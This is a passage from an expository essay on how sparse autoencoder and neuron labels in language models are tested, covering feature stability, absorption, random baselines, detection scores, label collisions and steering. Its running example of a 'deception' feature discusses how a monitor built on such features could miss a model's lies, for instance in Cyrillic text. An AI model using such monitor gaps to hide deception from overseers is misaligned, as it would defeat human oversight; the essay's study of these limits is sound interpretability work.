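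Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more hopeful about individual features. They prove that two dictionaries must agree, apart from the order and scale of their entries, under strict conditions: each activation mixes at most k features, both dictionaries rebuild it perfectly, no two such mixtures give the same result, and the data are varied enough. Real SAEs rebuild activations imperfectly, so they can only approach this ideal. On a real language model, top-k SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.80 between paired features. This average isn't the share of features that recur, since it would be 0.80 if, for example, 60% of pairs matched perfectly and 40% had a similarity of 0.5.

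It is also unclear whether top-k SAEs are the best choice for stability. Paulo and Belrose found that the older ReLU design produced more consistent features across seeds, and in Gerasimov and colleagues' tests it had almost no unstable features. However, it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

A feature that recurs under every seed is not an accident of the seed, but recurrence doesn't show that later layers use it, since all the dictionaries have the same objective and training text. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report stability whenever they evaluate an SAE. Measuring stability would be an easy first check for feature 4,117, because a label for a feature that appears in only one of twenty dictionaries needs much more support than a label for one that appears in all of them.

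### Splitting and absorption

The size of the dictionary also affects which features it contains. Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this using an easy-to-check property, the first letter of a word. In the benchmark that grew out of their work, researchers give the model prompts such as "lion has the first letter:", train a probe on its activations to find the direction that encodes the letter, and look for the SAE features that best predict it. In the SAEs they examined, some features looked like first-letter detectors, but none identified the letter as well as the probe.

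Absorption is one reason a label may not correspond to one stable mechanism. A feature that seems to mean "starts with L" stays off for certain L words, and a more specific feature, such as one for "lion", carries the information about the letter instead. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts absorption as complete only when the main features for the letter are all practically inactive and one other feature supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the letter probe's direction.

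The training objective rewards absorption, as a simple case shows. Let u be a direction for "starts with L" and v a perpendicular direction for "lion", both of length one. The activation for "lion" is u + v. A dictionary with one entry for each direction rebuilds it with two activities of 1, so the sparsity penalty ‖f‖₁ is 2. Now replace the "lion" entry with a blend of both directions:

w = (u + v)/√2

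One activity of √2 now rebuilds the same activation exactly, and the penalty falls to about 1.41, so the "L" entry can stay off for "lion". Chanin and colleagues found that adjusting the SAE's settings reduced absorption but didn't eliminate it.

The same could happen to feature 4,117. If the dictionary also had a feature for phishing emails, that feature might absorb the information that such emails deceive people, and 4,117 would stay off when the model read one. A labelling model that looks for what a feature's active texts have in common would miss this, because it is not given the texts on which the feature wrongly stays off. But the probe did find a direction for the first letter, so absorption is evidence that the SAE failed to isolate a mechanism, not that the model had none.

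Splitting is a different problem, in which one feature in a small dictionary is replaced by several in a larger one. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the usual test. Researchers measure how well the best single feature detects a letter, then add a second feature. If the detection score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by more than 0.03, they conclude that the letter is split between features. This might happen if one feature covered capital L and another small l.

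Splitting would be harmless if it eventually stopped at features that couldn't be divided further. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give two reasons to doubt that it does. First, they moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some could replace existing features that behaved similarly, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. Second, they trained an SAE on the decoder of another SAE, treating each feature's direction as an activation to decompose. Features from the large dictionary often decomposed into combinations of features from a smaller one, so they were not elementary.

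Suppose a model represents three kinds of deceit (lies, flattery and forgery) and three settings (letters, conversations and accounts) with six directions, one for each. A large enough SAE could instead learn nine features, one for each combination of deceit and setting, and a labelling model could call one of them "forged letters". The label would fit every text that activates the feature, even though the model has no separate component for forged letters.

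Features with similar labels can also have different mechanisms. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes two features that are active on the word "green" when a model reads a question about the colour of grass. Both activate most strongly on similar examples and promote similar words, but they affect the model's behaviour differently, so the label "green" covers two mechanisms in this case.

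### Good labels from random networks

A simple way to check a method is to apply it where there is nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained SAEs on language models of up to about 7 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. A labelling model described 100 features from each SAE, and a judge used the labels to predict where each feature was active. For the largest model, labels from the random copies predicted activity about as well as labels from the trained model. The gap was wider for the smallest models.

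A model with random weights can't predict text, so its features have no learned function for a label to describe. But it still processes a given word in much the same way each time, so its activations carry information about which word is in the input. An SAE can extract a feature for "return" from those activations, and the label "the word 'return'" is then true as a claim about which inputs activate the feature. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word new random numbers, the judge did little better than chance.

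They also found a difference that the scores had missed. In trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of words, but in the random copies they mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. The result therefore casts more doubt on labels for single words than on a label like "deception", which should apply to stories that share almost no vocabulary. Gerasimov and colleagues found another difference when they trained SAEs on a random copy of GPT-2. Few features recurred across seeds, though the labels could still score highly.

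In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and restricted what the SAE could learn. In their most successful baseline, each decoder column started in a random direction and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that direction. Labels from these SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for labels from ordinary SAEs. Some of the restricted SAEs' labels were quite abstract, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". On a test of editing facts, such as changing which country the model places Paris in without changing the language people speak there, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and ordinary ones scored 0.72.

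This baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, so training can tilt it a long way towards something in the model. The encoder was also trained. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder completely, one SAE design explained 58% of the variation in the activations instead of 85%, and editing scores in another fell to around 0.6. The ordinary SAEs had learned something, but little of it showed in their scores on the usual tests.

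In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variation. The top-k design recovered 43% of the true directions, and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. When every direction was equally common, the top-k SAE recovered nearly all of them. Because the data were built from separate directions, the failures can't be due to a network that works in some other way. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs". The bias towards common features still matters for a label like "deception", since a model may lie to its users only rarely.

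### The strong feature hypothesis

Paulo and Belrose describe how some researchers had hoped that SAEs could list all of a model's features, so that someone might check the list and establish that the model will never lie. This plan depends on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that everything a network represents has its own direction, that each direction has one meaning people can understand in isolation, and that a large enough catalogue of these directions would therefore describe the whole computation. The weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions is well supported, but it doesn't imply any of these stronger claims.

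There are several reasons to doubt the strong version. First, nobody has said what counts as a single meaning. It is unclear, for example, whether "dog" should have one direction or one for each breed, and splitting suggests that a larger dictionary will always divide it more finely. Second, a computation can need intermediate results that stand for nothing outside it. Someone who adds 47 and 38 on paper carries a 1, which makes sense only as a step in the procedure. A network may have features like this, and a labelling model that sees only the input texts would either find no label or invent one. Third, a feature can do a more general job than its strongest examples suggest. It might signal to later layers that a noun is plural, even though those examples are all about one kind of plural noun.

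The most serious doubt is that a network may not need an explicit representation of everything it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that much knowledge is tacit. A chess program may always move its knights legally through the interaction of many small routines, without any part that states the rule for knights. A model might mislead users in the same way, through a combination of tendencies to please them, sound certain and avoid admitting mistakes. It would then deceive people without having a deception feature, so even a perfect catalogue of its features would not include one.

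Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adds experimental evidence that a direction need not have one meaning. He trained a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it. He also trained two directions that each produced one task, but an unrelated third when he added them together. These results show that a direction may not determine an effect unless its strength is also specified. However, he trained the directions to behave this way, so the results don't show that the directions models normally use do the same.

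Researchers who use SAEs can accept most of this. In a discussion on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq pointed out that replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction usually made the model as bad as one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. Neel Nanda agreed that this seemed true but guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway. Leask and colleagues also say that SAEs could be useful, and suggest choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. Paulo and Belrose call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space.

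That is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a way to generate hypotheses. An auditor who finds a suspicious feature can investigate it, even if another dictionary would have divided the space differently. The defence doesn't help someone who searches a dictionary, finds no active deception feature and concludes that the model is honest, because that inference is sound only if the dictionary is complete. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models fully, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

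### The return to neurons

If the trouble comes from the dictionary, one solution is to label the model's neurons instead, since they don't change with the seed or dictionary size chosen for an SAE. Researchers had given up on labelling neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things, but in late 2026 several groups argued that giving up had been a mistake.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata published by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He argues that many apparent mixtures come from a neuron gradually extending its job to neighbouring cases. One began by detecting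 the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how weak activity can be and still count, and on what a reader regards as one thing.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion study, reports more systematic measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its blocks of neurons, or "experts". When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts on each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They traced what each neuron receives from earlier neurons and how later ones use its output, and found that most neurons have one function or one that far outweighs the rest. A judge given a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activate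 the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description reversed 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons have several meanings.

The 73% is more impressive than the 95%, because random text is an easy comparison. Most random passages contain neither deception nor crime fiction, so either label would score well for feature 4,117. The replacement test is harder to pass, since a wrong description would put the wrong values back into the network.

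Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post from Anthropic's Fellows programme, study what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. Each neuron adds one fixed direction, multiplied by its activity, to the residual stream, a running total that later layers take as input. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron activates on both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel, so it seems to have two meanings if we look only at its inputs, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reports that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled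 examples.

Critics have mostly questioned how far these results extend. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's test of weak activities on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire had also left one expert untouched because it is always on. If that expert is counted, Goodfire's model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. inneratom-ai had not yet tested the claim that most neurons have one job, and these figures don't contradict it. But a person can't read an explanation that involves 286,000 neurons for a single token, even if each label is clear.

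Other evidence is mixed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's computations can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. But in AlexNet, an older image network, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found neurons a worse basis than directions computed from the overall pattern of activity. Part of the disagreement is about terminology. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers call a unit "monosemantic" if its inputs form a coherent set, if it has a short description, if it plays one causal role, or if nobody can split it, and that a unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another. For example, the "John" neuron plays one causal role even though, on a casual reading, its inputs don't form a coherent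 set.

### What becomes of the old labels?

If the advocates of neurons are right, do the labels already given to thousands of SAE features still refer to anything?

An SAE feature's label may or may not name a single mechanism, just as the name of a star group may or may not name a physical system. The Pleiades are a cluster of stars that formed together and are bound by gravity. The stars of Orion lie at very different distances and only look like a group from Earth. Both names stayed in use after astronomers learned what stars are, but only "the Pleiades" turned out to name a physical system. Suppose direction 4,117 is labeled "deception". If it nearly coincides with the output of one neuron, or of several that always work together, the label can also apply to those neurons, provided it was right in the first place. If the direction is instead a blend of neurons for flattery, money and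 quoted speech, which the SAE combined because stories about swindlers contain all three, then "deception" names none of those neurons, even though they are real.

The change of unit matters less on Lewis's account, because the role that fixes what "the deception mechanism" refers to doesn't specify whether the mechanism is an SAE feature, a neuron or a group of neurons. The label could turn out to have referred to a set of forty neurons. On a mixed account like Psillos's, it refers to those neurons only if they made direction 4,117 active in roughly the way the researcher believed. On any account, it is still true that direction 4,117 was active on twenty stories and that adding it changed the model's answers in the way she measured.

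Neurons and dictionary features may also describe different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects networks to compress many features into the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not into the neurons. If she is right, we would still need dictionaries of the residual stream even if we had good labels for neurons, and an old label from such a dictionary might refer to something no single neuron contains.

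A researcher can find out which case she has by comparing direction 4,117 with the outputs of the neurons that feed it, switching those neurons off separately and together, and checking whether the results match the effect of removing the direction. She should not copy the label to the neurons before doing this, for the same reason that nobody should have copied it from feature 4,117 to feature 812. If one neuron is responsible, she will have found a component of the model itself, but she will still have to find out whether it responds to deception or to crime fiction.

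## How well do labels predict when a feature is active?

If a label's input claim is true, the label should predict the feature's activity on new texts. Researchers test thousands of labels this way, using a second language model as a judge. The judge is given the label but not the feature's activity, which it has to predict.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the first of these tests, simulation, in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. The judge predicts how active the neuron is on each token of a passage, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 if the predictions are no better than chance. Bills and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Over 1,000 labels reached 0.8,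 but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring label might do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because such labels are "simply describing a correlation". Feldhus and Kopf add that the judge is also an opaque model, so a high score may partly reflect the judge's skill at spotting patterns.

Simulation is expensive because the judge must predict the feature's activation on every token. Paulo and colleagues replaced it with easier questions. In detection, the judge reads a whole passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the judge decides whether these are the ones where the feature is active. A label that names the right words but leaves out the context they need can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Both tests cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. When people rated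 81 labels against passages, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

The scores also depend on how researchers set up the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied four aspects of the procedure on two language models. Together, these choices changed the scores more than the SAE's design did. Detection was the most stable score, while fuzzing was unreliable under every condition. Even when the average score held steady, the features that ranked highest changed with the text collection and the sample. A label's detection score is therefore hard to compare with a score from another study.

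### A small detection test

Suppose a researcher tests the label "deception" for feature 4,117 on 200 passages. The feature is active on 100 of them, all from crime fiction. Of these, 90 contain deception and 10 are murder stories in which everyone tells the truth. The other 100 are random passages on which the feature is inactive, and two of them contain deception. A judge who applies the label perfectly picks out 92 of the 200 passages.

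Precision = 90/92 ≈ 0.98

Recall = 90/100 = 0.90

Precision is the share of the judge's chosen passages that activate the feature. Recall is the share of all activating passages that the judge chooses. Both are high, so "deception" looks like a good label.

Suppose the researcher keeps the 100 active passages but replaces the random ones with 100 phishing emails, false invoices and forged letters, none of which activate the feature. The judge picks all 100 of these. Recall stays at 0.90, but precision falls to 90/190, or about 0.47. The feature and label are the same, but the first test contained too few passages on which "deception" and "crime fiction" make different predictions.

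Using equal numbers of active and inactive passages also hides how broad a label is. Paulo and colleagues note that a given SAE feature is typically active on fewer than 0.01% of passages. Suppose feature 4,117 is active on exactly 0.01%, and 2% of all other passages contain deception. In a million passages, the label would then fit 90 of the 100 active ones and about 20,000 inactive ones, for a precision of about 0.4%. A monitor that used this feature to find deception would miss nearly all of it, even though the label passed the first test.

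### Labels that are too broad

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the same weakness with a real neuron, which is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covers every use of "stop" gets a high simulation score, because it correctly predicts activity on all the strongest examples and the test contains few other uses of "stop". The problem gets worse as SAEs get larger and their features more specific, because random text is then even less likely to contain the cases that would show that a label is too broad.

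Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, calculate how easily a test can miss such a mistake. Bills and colleagues scored each label on ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activity and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if at least one of the random passages contains "2001". If a fraction p of all passages do, the probability of this is

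1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the test has about a 0.5% chance of catching the mistake. The label would usually get a perfect score even though half of what it covers is wrong.

Huang and colleagues then measured how often confident labels were wrong. They randomly sampled 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron was active on those words or phrases. They also searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether these fit the label. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence but active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 labels, the original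 score did not predict accuracy; its correlation with F1, which combines precision and recall, was −0.1.

These were neurons in an old model, labeled by GPT-4. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for SAE features score considerably higher than labels for neurons. But *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an informal check in which language models turned SAE labels into search patterns, and only about half the labels were almost perfect, while the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The check could only cover labels that a search pattern can express, so it provides little evidence about labels like "deception".

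One remedy is to test labels on harder passages. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) uses close negatives, which are sentences that don't activate the feature but closely resemble ones that do. The paper found that these exposed false labels better than ordinary negatives did, and that existing methods tend to produce labels that are too broad. For feature 4,117, the phishing emails would be close negatives for "deception", and honest letters about a burglary might be for "crime fiction".

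Another remedy is to have a model write new texts that fit the label and see whether they activate the feature. EleutherAI, a research group whose members developed detection and fuzzing, tried this in 2024 on 300 labels for GPT-2 features. For many labels, none of the sentences activated the feature, though this may have been partly due to the model that wrote them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose label on Neuronpedia, a public online directory of features, was about web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, but texts about the programming language Dart did. Another feature had a label about third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

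Broad labels may be especially common for abstract behaviour. People can express reasoning in many ways, for example, but it usually comes with a few stock words, such as "therefore" and "let us". *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) finds, in a simplified mathematical setting, that training an SAE to have few active features can lead it to keep the stock words of such a behaviour and lose the rest. The resulting feature would be active on most texts that contain reasoning, so the label "reasoning" would score well, even though the feature would be responding to the stock words. Deception also has stock words, but a model doesn't need them to give a user a false figure.

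### How the dataset changes a neuron's apparent meaning

A researcher can also get a misleading label by taking all her examples from one kind of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT. Among questions from the website Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about events on particular dates, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In novels, they were about characters taking documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie out of something. Each set had a clear pattern, but the patterns had little to do with one another.

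Neuron 221 was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for patterns in sets of ten top sentences from four text collections. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets, compared with 14% of sets of ten random sentences. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. But when the researchers replaced the neurons with random directions, both people found patterns in 82% of the sets.

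Their explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close to one another and share a subject. Each collection also occupies its own region of activation space, so the top sentences differ between collections. A pattern in the top examples may therefore reflect how BERT arranges sentences in general, rather than any special meaning of the chosen direction.

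SAE features are less prone to this illusion than BERT's neurons. A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, so every collection has ten sentences that rank highest for it, whereas an SAE feature can stay off throughout a collection. But the choice of text still matters. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in a large SAE were never active in a 10-million-token sample of web text, compared with only 1% in a collection closer to the SAE's training data. If the twenty swindler stories for 4,117 all came from a collection of novels, the researcher should repeat the search in emails, news reports and chat logs before she accepts any label.

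### The same sentences in Serbian

When a researcher changes the text collection, subject and style change too. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, changes much less by using Serbian, which has two alphabets in everyday use, Latin and Cyrillic. A fixed rule converts Cyrillic text into Latin without changing the words or their meaning, so a feature that tracks meaning should be active on both versions of a sentence.

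Karne took 300 sentences from news, instructional and travel texts, in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Claude wrote a reworded version of each, which native speakers checked and corrected. Karne then ran the sentences through Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, and recorded which SAE features were active on the last token of each.

Many features did seem to follow meaning across languages. Karne measured the overlap between two sentences as the number of features active on both, divided by the number active on either. The average overlap was 0.39 between an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, compared with 0.13 between unrelated sentences in the two languages. It was 0.73 between versions of the same Serbian sentence in the two alphabets.

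To test individual labels, Karne kept a feature for a given sentence only if it was active on both the English original and the reworded Russian version. Neither Serbian version played any part in this selection. A language model then discarded features whose labels described spelling, formatting or a particular language, leaving labels such as "diseases and conditions". Each remaining feature, paired with a sentence that had selected it, counted as one case. The miss rate for a version of the sentences was

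miss rate = cases in which the feature is inactive on that version / all cases

The miss rates, in percent, were:

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, the average for the two Serbian versions is 30.1%, about four times the rate for reworded English. But the way the features were selected exaggerates this gap. Every feature had already been active on the English original, so it was likely to be active on an English rewording too, whereas no Serbian sentences were used in the selection. Karne therefore says that the measured gaps between languages are upper bounds.

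The comparison between the alphabets doesn't have this problem, because the selection used neither alphabet. At layer 16, the miss rates were nearly equal. By layer 53, the rate for Cyrillic was 1.35 times the rate for Latin, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.23 to 1.48. Labels from a different model gave a ratio of 1.36, and the gap also grew with depth in two smaller Gemma models. Karne suggests that the model learned less from Serbian Cyrillic because that script is rarer on the web. This explanation fits the order of the miss rates, but Karne did not test it directly.

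It is less clear how many of the misses are due to the label. Karne inspected 60 of them by hand. The label at least partly fitted the feature's top examples in 92% of cases, but the concept it named was present in the missed sentence in only 58%. In the other 42%, the label gave no reason to expect activity in Serbian, so the miss did not contradict it. The label had already failed on the English sentence, where the feature was active without the concept. For example, one sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands doesn't seem to be about emergency preparedness, but a feature with that label was active on its English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions, though not on the Cyrillic version.

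Karne also recorded activity only on the last token. A feature for athletes might be active on the word "skier" but off by the end of the sentence, which would count as a miss. This could inflate the miss rates in every language, and by different amounts because word order differs. It is less likely to explain the gap between the two Serbian versions, which have the same word order, although the model splits Cyrillic words into about 15% more tokens.

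The difference between the alphabets is still a problem for anyone who relies on labels. If a feature labelled "deception" became active on a lie in Latin script but not on the same lie in Cyrillic, a monitor could miss the second, and its users couldn't tell this from the label. Correcting the label would also be hard, because a researcher would have to test other languages to find out whether "deception, mostly in English" predicted the activity better.

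### One label for 101 features

The tests so far check whether a label fits one feature, but a label can fit that feature perfectly and also fit a hundred others. McCann (2026) calls this "descriptive collision" in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*.

McCann analysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand for an earlier study of two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. (The counts given for the two models, 470 and 277, add up to 747, and the one duplicate McCann mentions doesn't account for the difference.) The experts used only 235 different labels. About 82% of features shared a label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". These 101 came from 18 sites in the models, where a site is one type of component in one layer.

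To measure how much a label reveals about which feature it belongs to, McCann used information theory. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that could equally well go either way. Picking out one feature from N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits. If n features share a label, someone who reads the label still needs log₂ n bits to pick out the right one. The average information that a label provides is therefore

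I = log₂ N − Σ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ

where the sum runs over all the different labels and nₐ is the number of features with label a. Take four features, two labelled "plural nouns", one "legal clauses" and one "Arabic script". Picking one out takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Half the time, the label is "plural nouns" and 1 bit remains unknown. Otherwise, nothing does. The average remainder is 0.5 bits, so the labels provide 1.5.

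Picking out one of 722 equally likely features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.50 bits. The labels provide 6.65 of those bits, or 70%. The remaining 2.85 bits equal the uncertainty of a choice among about seven equally likely features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2). The label "plural nouns", which 101 features share, accounts for (101/722) × log₂ 101, or about 0.93, of the remaining bits.

These numbers depend on which features the experts chose to label. McCann notes that many of the Gemma features came from the same area of meaning, and most of the most common labels concern singular and plural. A more varied sample would probably have fewer collisions. But McCann counted two labels as the same only if their wording was identical, so the 19 features labelled "plural NPs" (noun phrases) don't count as colliding with those labelled "plural nouns". McCann expects labels written by language models to collide even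 more, but did not measure this. If those labels are longer than the experts' average of three words, they may match exactly less often without distinguishing features any better.

McCann also offers a short proof that detection scores cannot reveal collisions. A detection score depends only on the label and on which test passages activate the feature, so two features with the same label that are active on exactly the same test passages get the same score.

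The proof is valid, but it assumes identical activity, which McCann acknowledges is a strong assumption. Suppose one feature is active on all plural nouns and another only on plural nouns in algebra. If the test includes enough plural nouns from outside algebra, the label "plural nouns" will have low precision for the second feature, which will lower that feature's detection score. Close negatives of the kind Ma and colleagues use can therefore expose some collisions. A simpler argument supports McCann's main point without the assumption. A feature's detection score doesn't depend on other features' labels, so it would stay the same if a hundred more features were labeled "plural nouns".

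McCann's proposed remedy is a discrimination score. For a feature f, the researcher finds the k other features whose activity overlaps most with its own. For each of these neighbours, g, she collects texts t⁺ on which f is active and g is not, and texts t⁻ on which g is active and f is not. The judge reads f's label and estimates how likely f is to be active on each text. The score is

S(f) = average over the k neighbours of P[J(t⁺) > J(t⁻)]

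where J is the judge's estimate and P is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher estimate to the text that activates f. A label that fits f and its neighbours equally well scores about 0.5.

Suppose one neighbour of feature 4,117 is active on swindler stories and phishing emails. Of the two features, only 4,117 is active on a murder story in which nobody lies, and only the neighbour is active on a phishing email. A judge given the label "deception" will wrongly pick the phishing email as more likely to activate 4,117, while a judge given "crime fiction" will correctly pick the murder story. Scoring against neighbouring features thus finds the texts that best distinguish the labels, so the researcher doesn't have to think of phishing emails herself.

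McCann has not yet tried the score on real features. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, it needs 32 comparisons per feature. EleutherAI earlier tested labels on texts from features with similar directions, but put the results in an appendix because the method didn't fully account for features that are active together. The score also can't distinguish two features that are always active on the same texts, the case covered by McCann's proof, because there are no texts t⁺ and t⁻ to compare. No description of their inputs could distinguish them either.

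McCann also suggests an easier correction, dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would then fall to about 0.009. This seems too harsh, because it penalises a label for being general even when it is true of every feature that has it. A researcher could also avoid most of the penalty by rewording the label slightly for each feature.

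Sharing a label may not be a fault. "Plural nouns" is a general term, like "red blood cell", which can properly apply to millions of cells. A network may need information about whether a noun is plural at many stages of its processing, so it would not be surprising to find a feature for this in several layers. McCann accepts that some collisions may be harmless for this reason. Of the 106 labels that experts used more than once, 60 applied to features in at least two layers.

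Some of the other collisions are harder to justify. Ten features labelled "she" all came from the same component of the same layer, so they cannot be copies of one feature at successive stages. The experts also noted differences that the labels leave out. Some "plural nouns" features had notes such as "algebra contexts" or "multiple languages", and one note ended "not sure if spurious".

A shared label causes the most trouble when it is used with "the". "A plural-noun feature" can be true of all 101 features, but on Lewis's account "the plural-noun feature" refers to none of them, because more than one fits. A safety plan to turn down "the deception feature" has the same problem if thirty features carry that label. The engineers could use an index number instead, but the label gives them no reason to choose 4,117 over the other twenty-nine.

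## Does changing a feature's activity show that its label is right?

A detection test records only when a feature is active, so even a perfect score doesn't test the claim about the feature's role. Researchers usually test that claim by changing the feature's activity and watching the output. In steering, they raise or lower the activity, for example by holding feature 4,117 at a high value while the model answers a question. In ablation, they remove the feature's contribution. If the answers change, they have found a causal effect as well as a correlation.

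Joshi and colleagues, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place such experiments on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". The lowest rung is association, such as whether 4,117 tends to be active when the model misleads someone. The middle rung is intervention, such as whether raising 4,117 makes misleading answers more common. The top rung is counterfactual, such as whether a particular answer the model has already given would have been honest if 4,117 had been off. Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on the rung above. Detection scores belong on the lowest rung, and steering and ablation belong on the middle one.

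### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Rhee cites the best-known case of steering, Anthropic's 2024 experiment with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude 3 Sonnet even described itself as the bridge.

The experiment supports the claim that, in this model, adding a large amount of this direction makes the output turn to the bridge on the kinds of prompt the researchers tried. In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, they had found a "control handle". The experiment does not show that the model relies on the feature whenever it mentions the bridge in ordinary use. No text drives the feature to ten times its maximum, and later layers may respond to such a value differently than to a normal one. The experiment also does not show that the model needs the feature to discuss the bridge, because raising a feature's activity does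 not test what happens when the feature is missing.

The label still has more support than the steering alone provides. The feature was active on texts about the bridge and also made the model write about the bridge. The topic that activates a feature can differ from the topic it promotes, as with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' feature for business text, which promotes talk of war.

### Keeping the reconstruction error

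An SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, and a careless edit mixes up the effect of the feature with the effect of the imperfection. Lamsiyah and colleagues write the activation as h and the list of feature activities as z. With D for the decoder and b for its offset, as before,

h = b + Dz + e

where e is the error, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild. To change a feature, the researcher replaces z with an edited list z′ and puts the error back:

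h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

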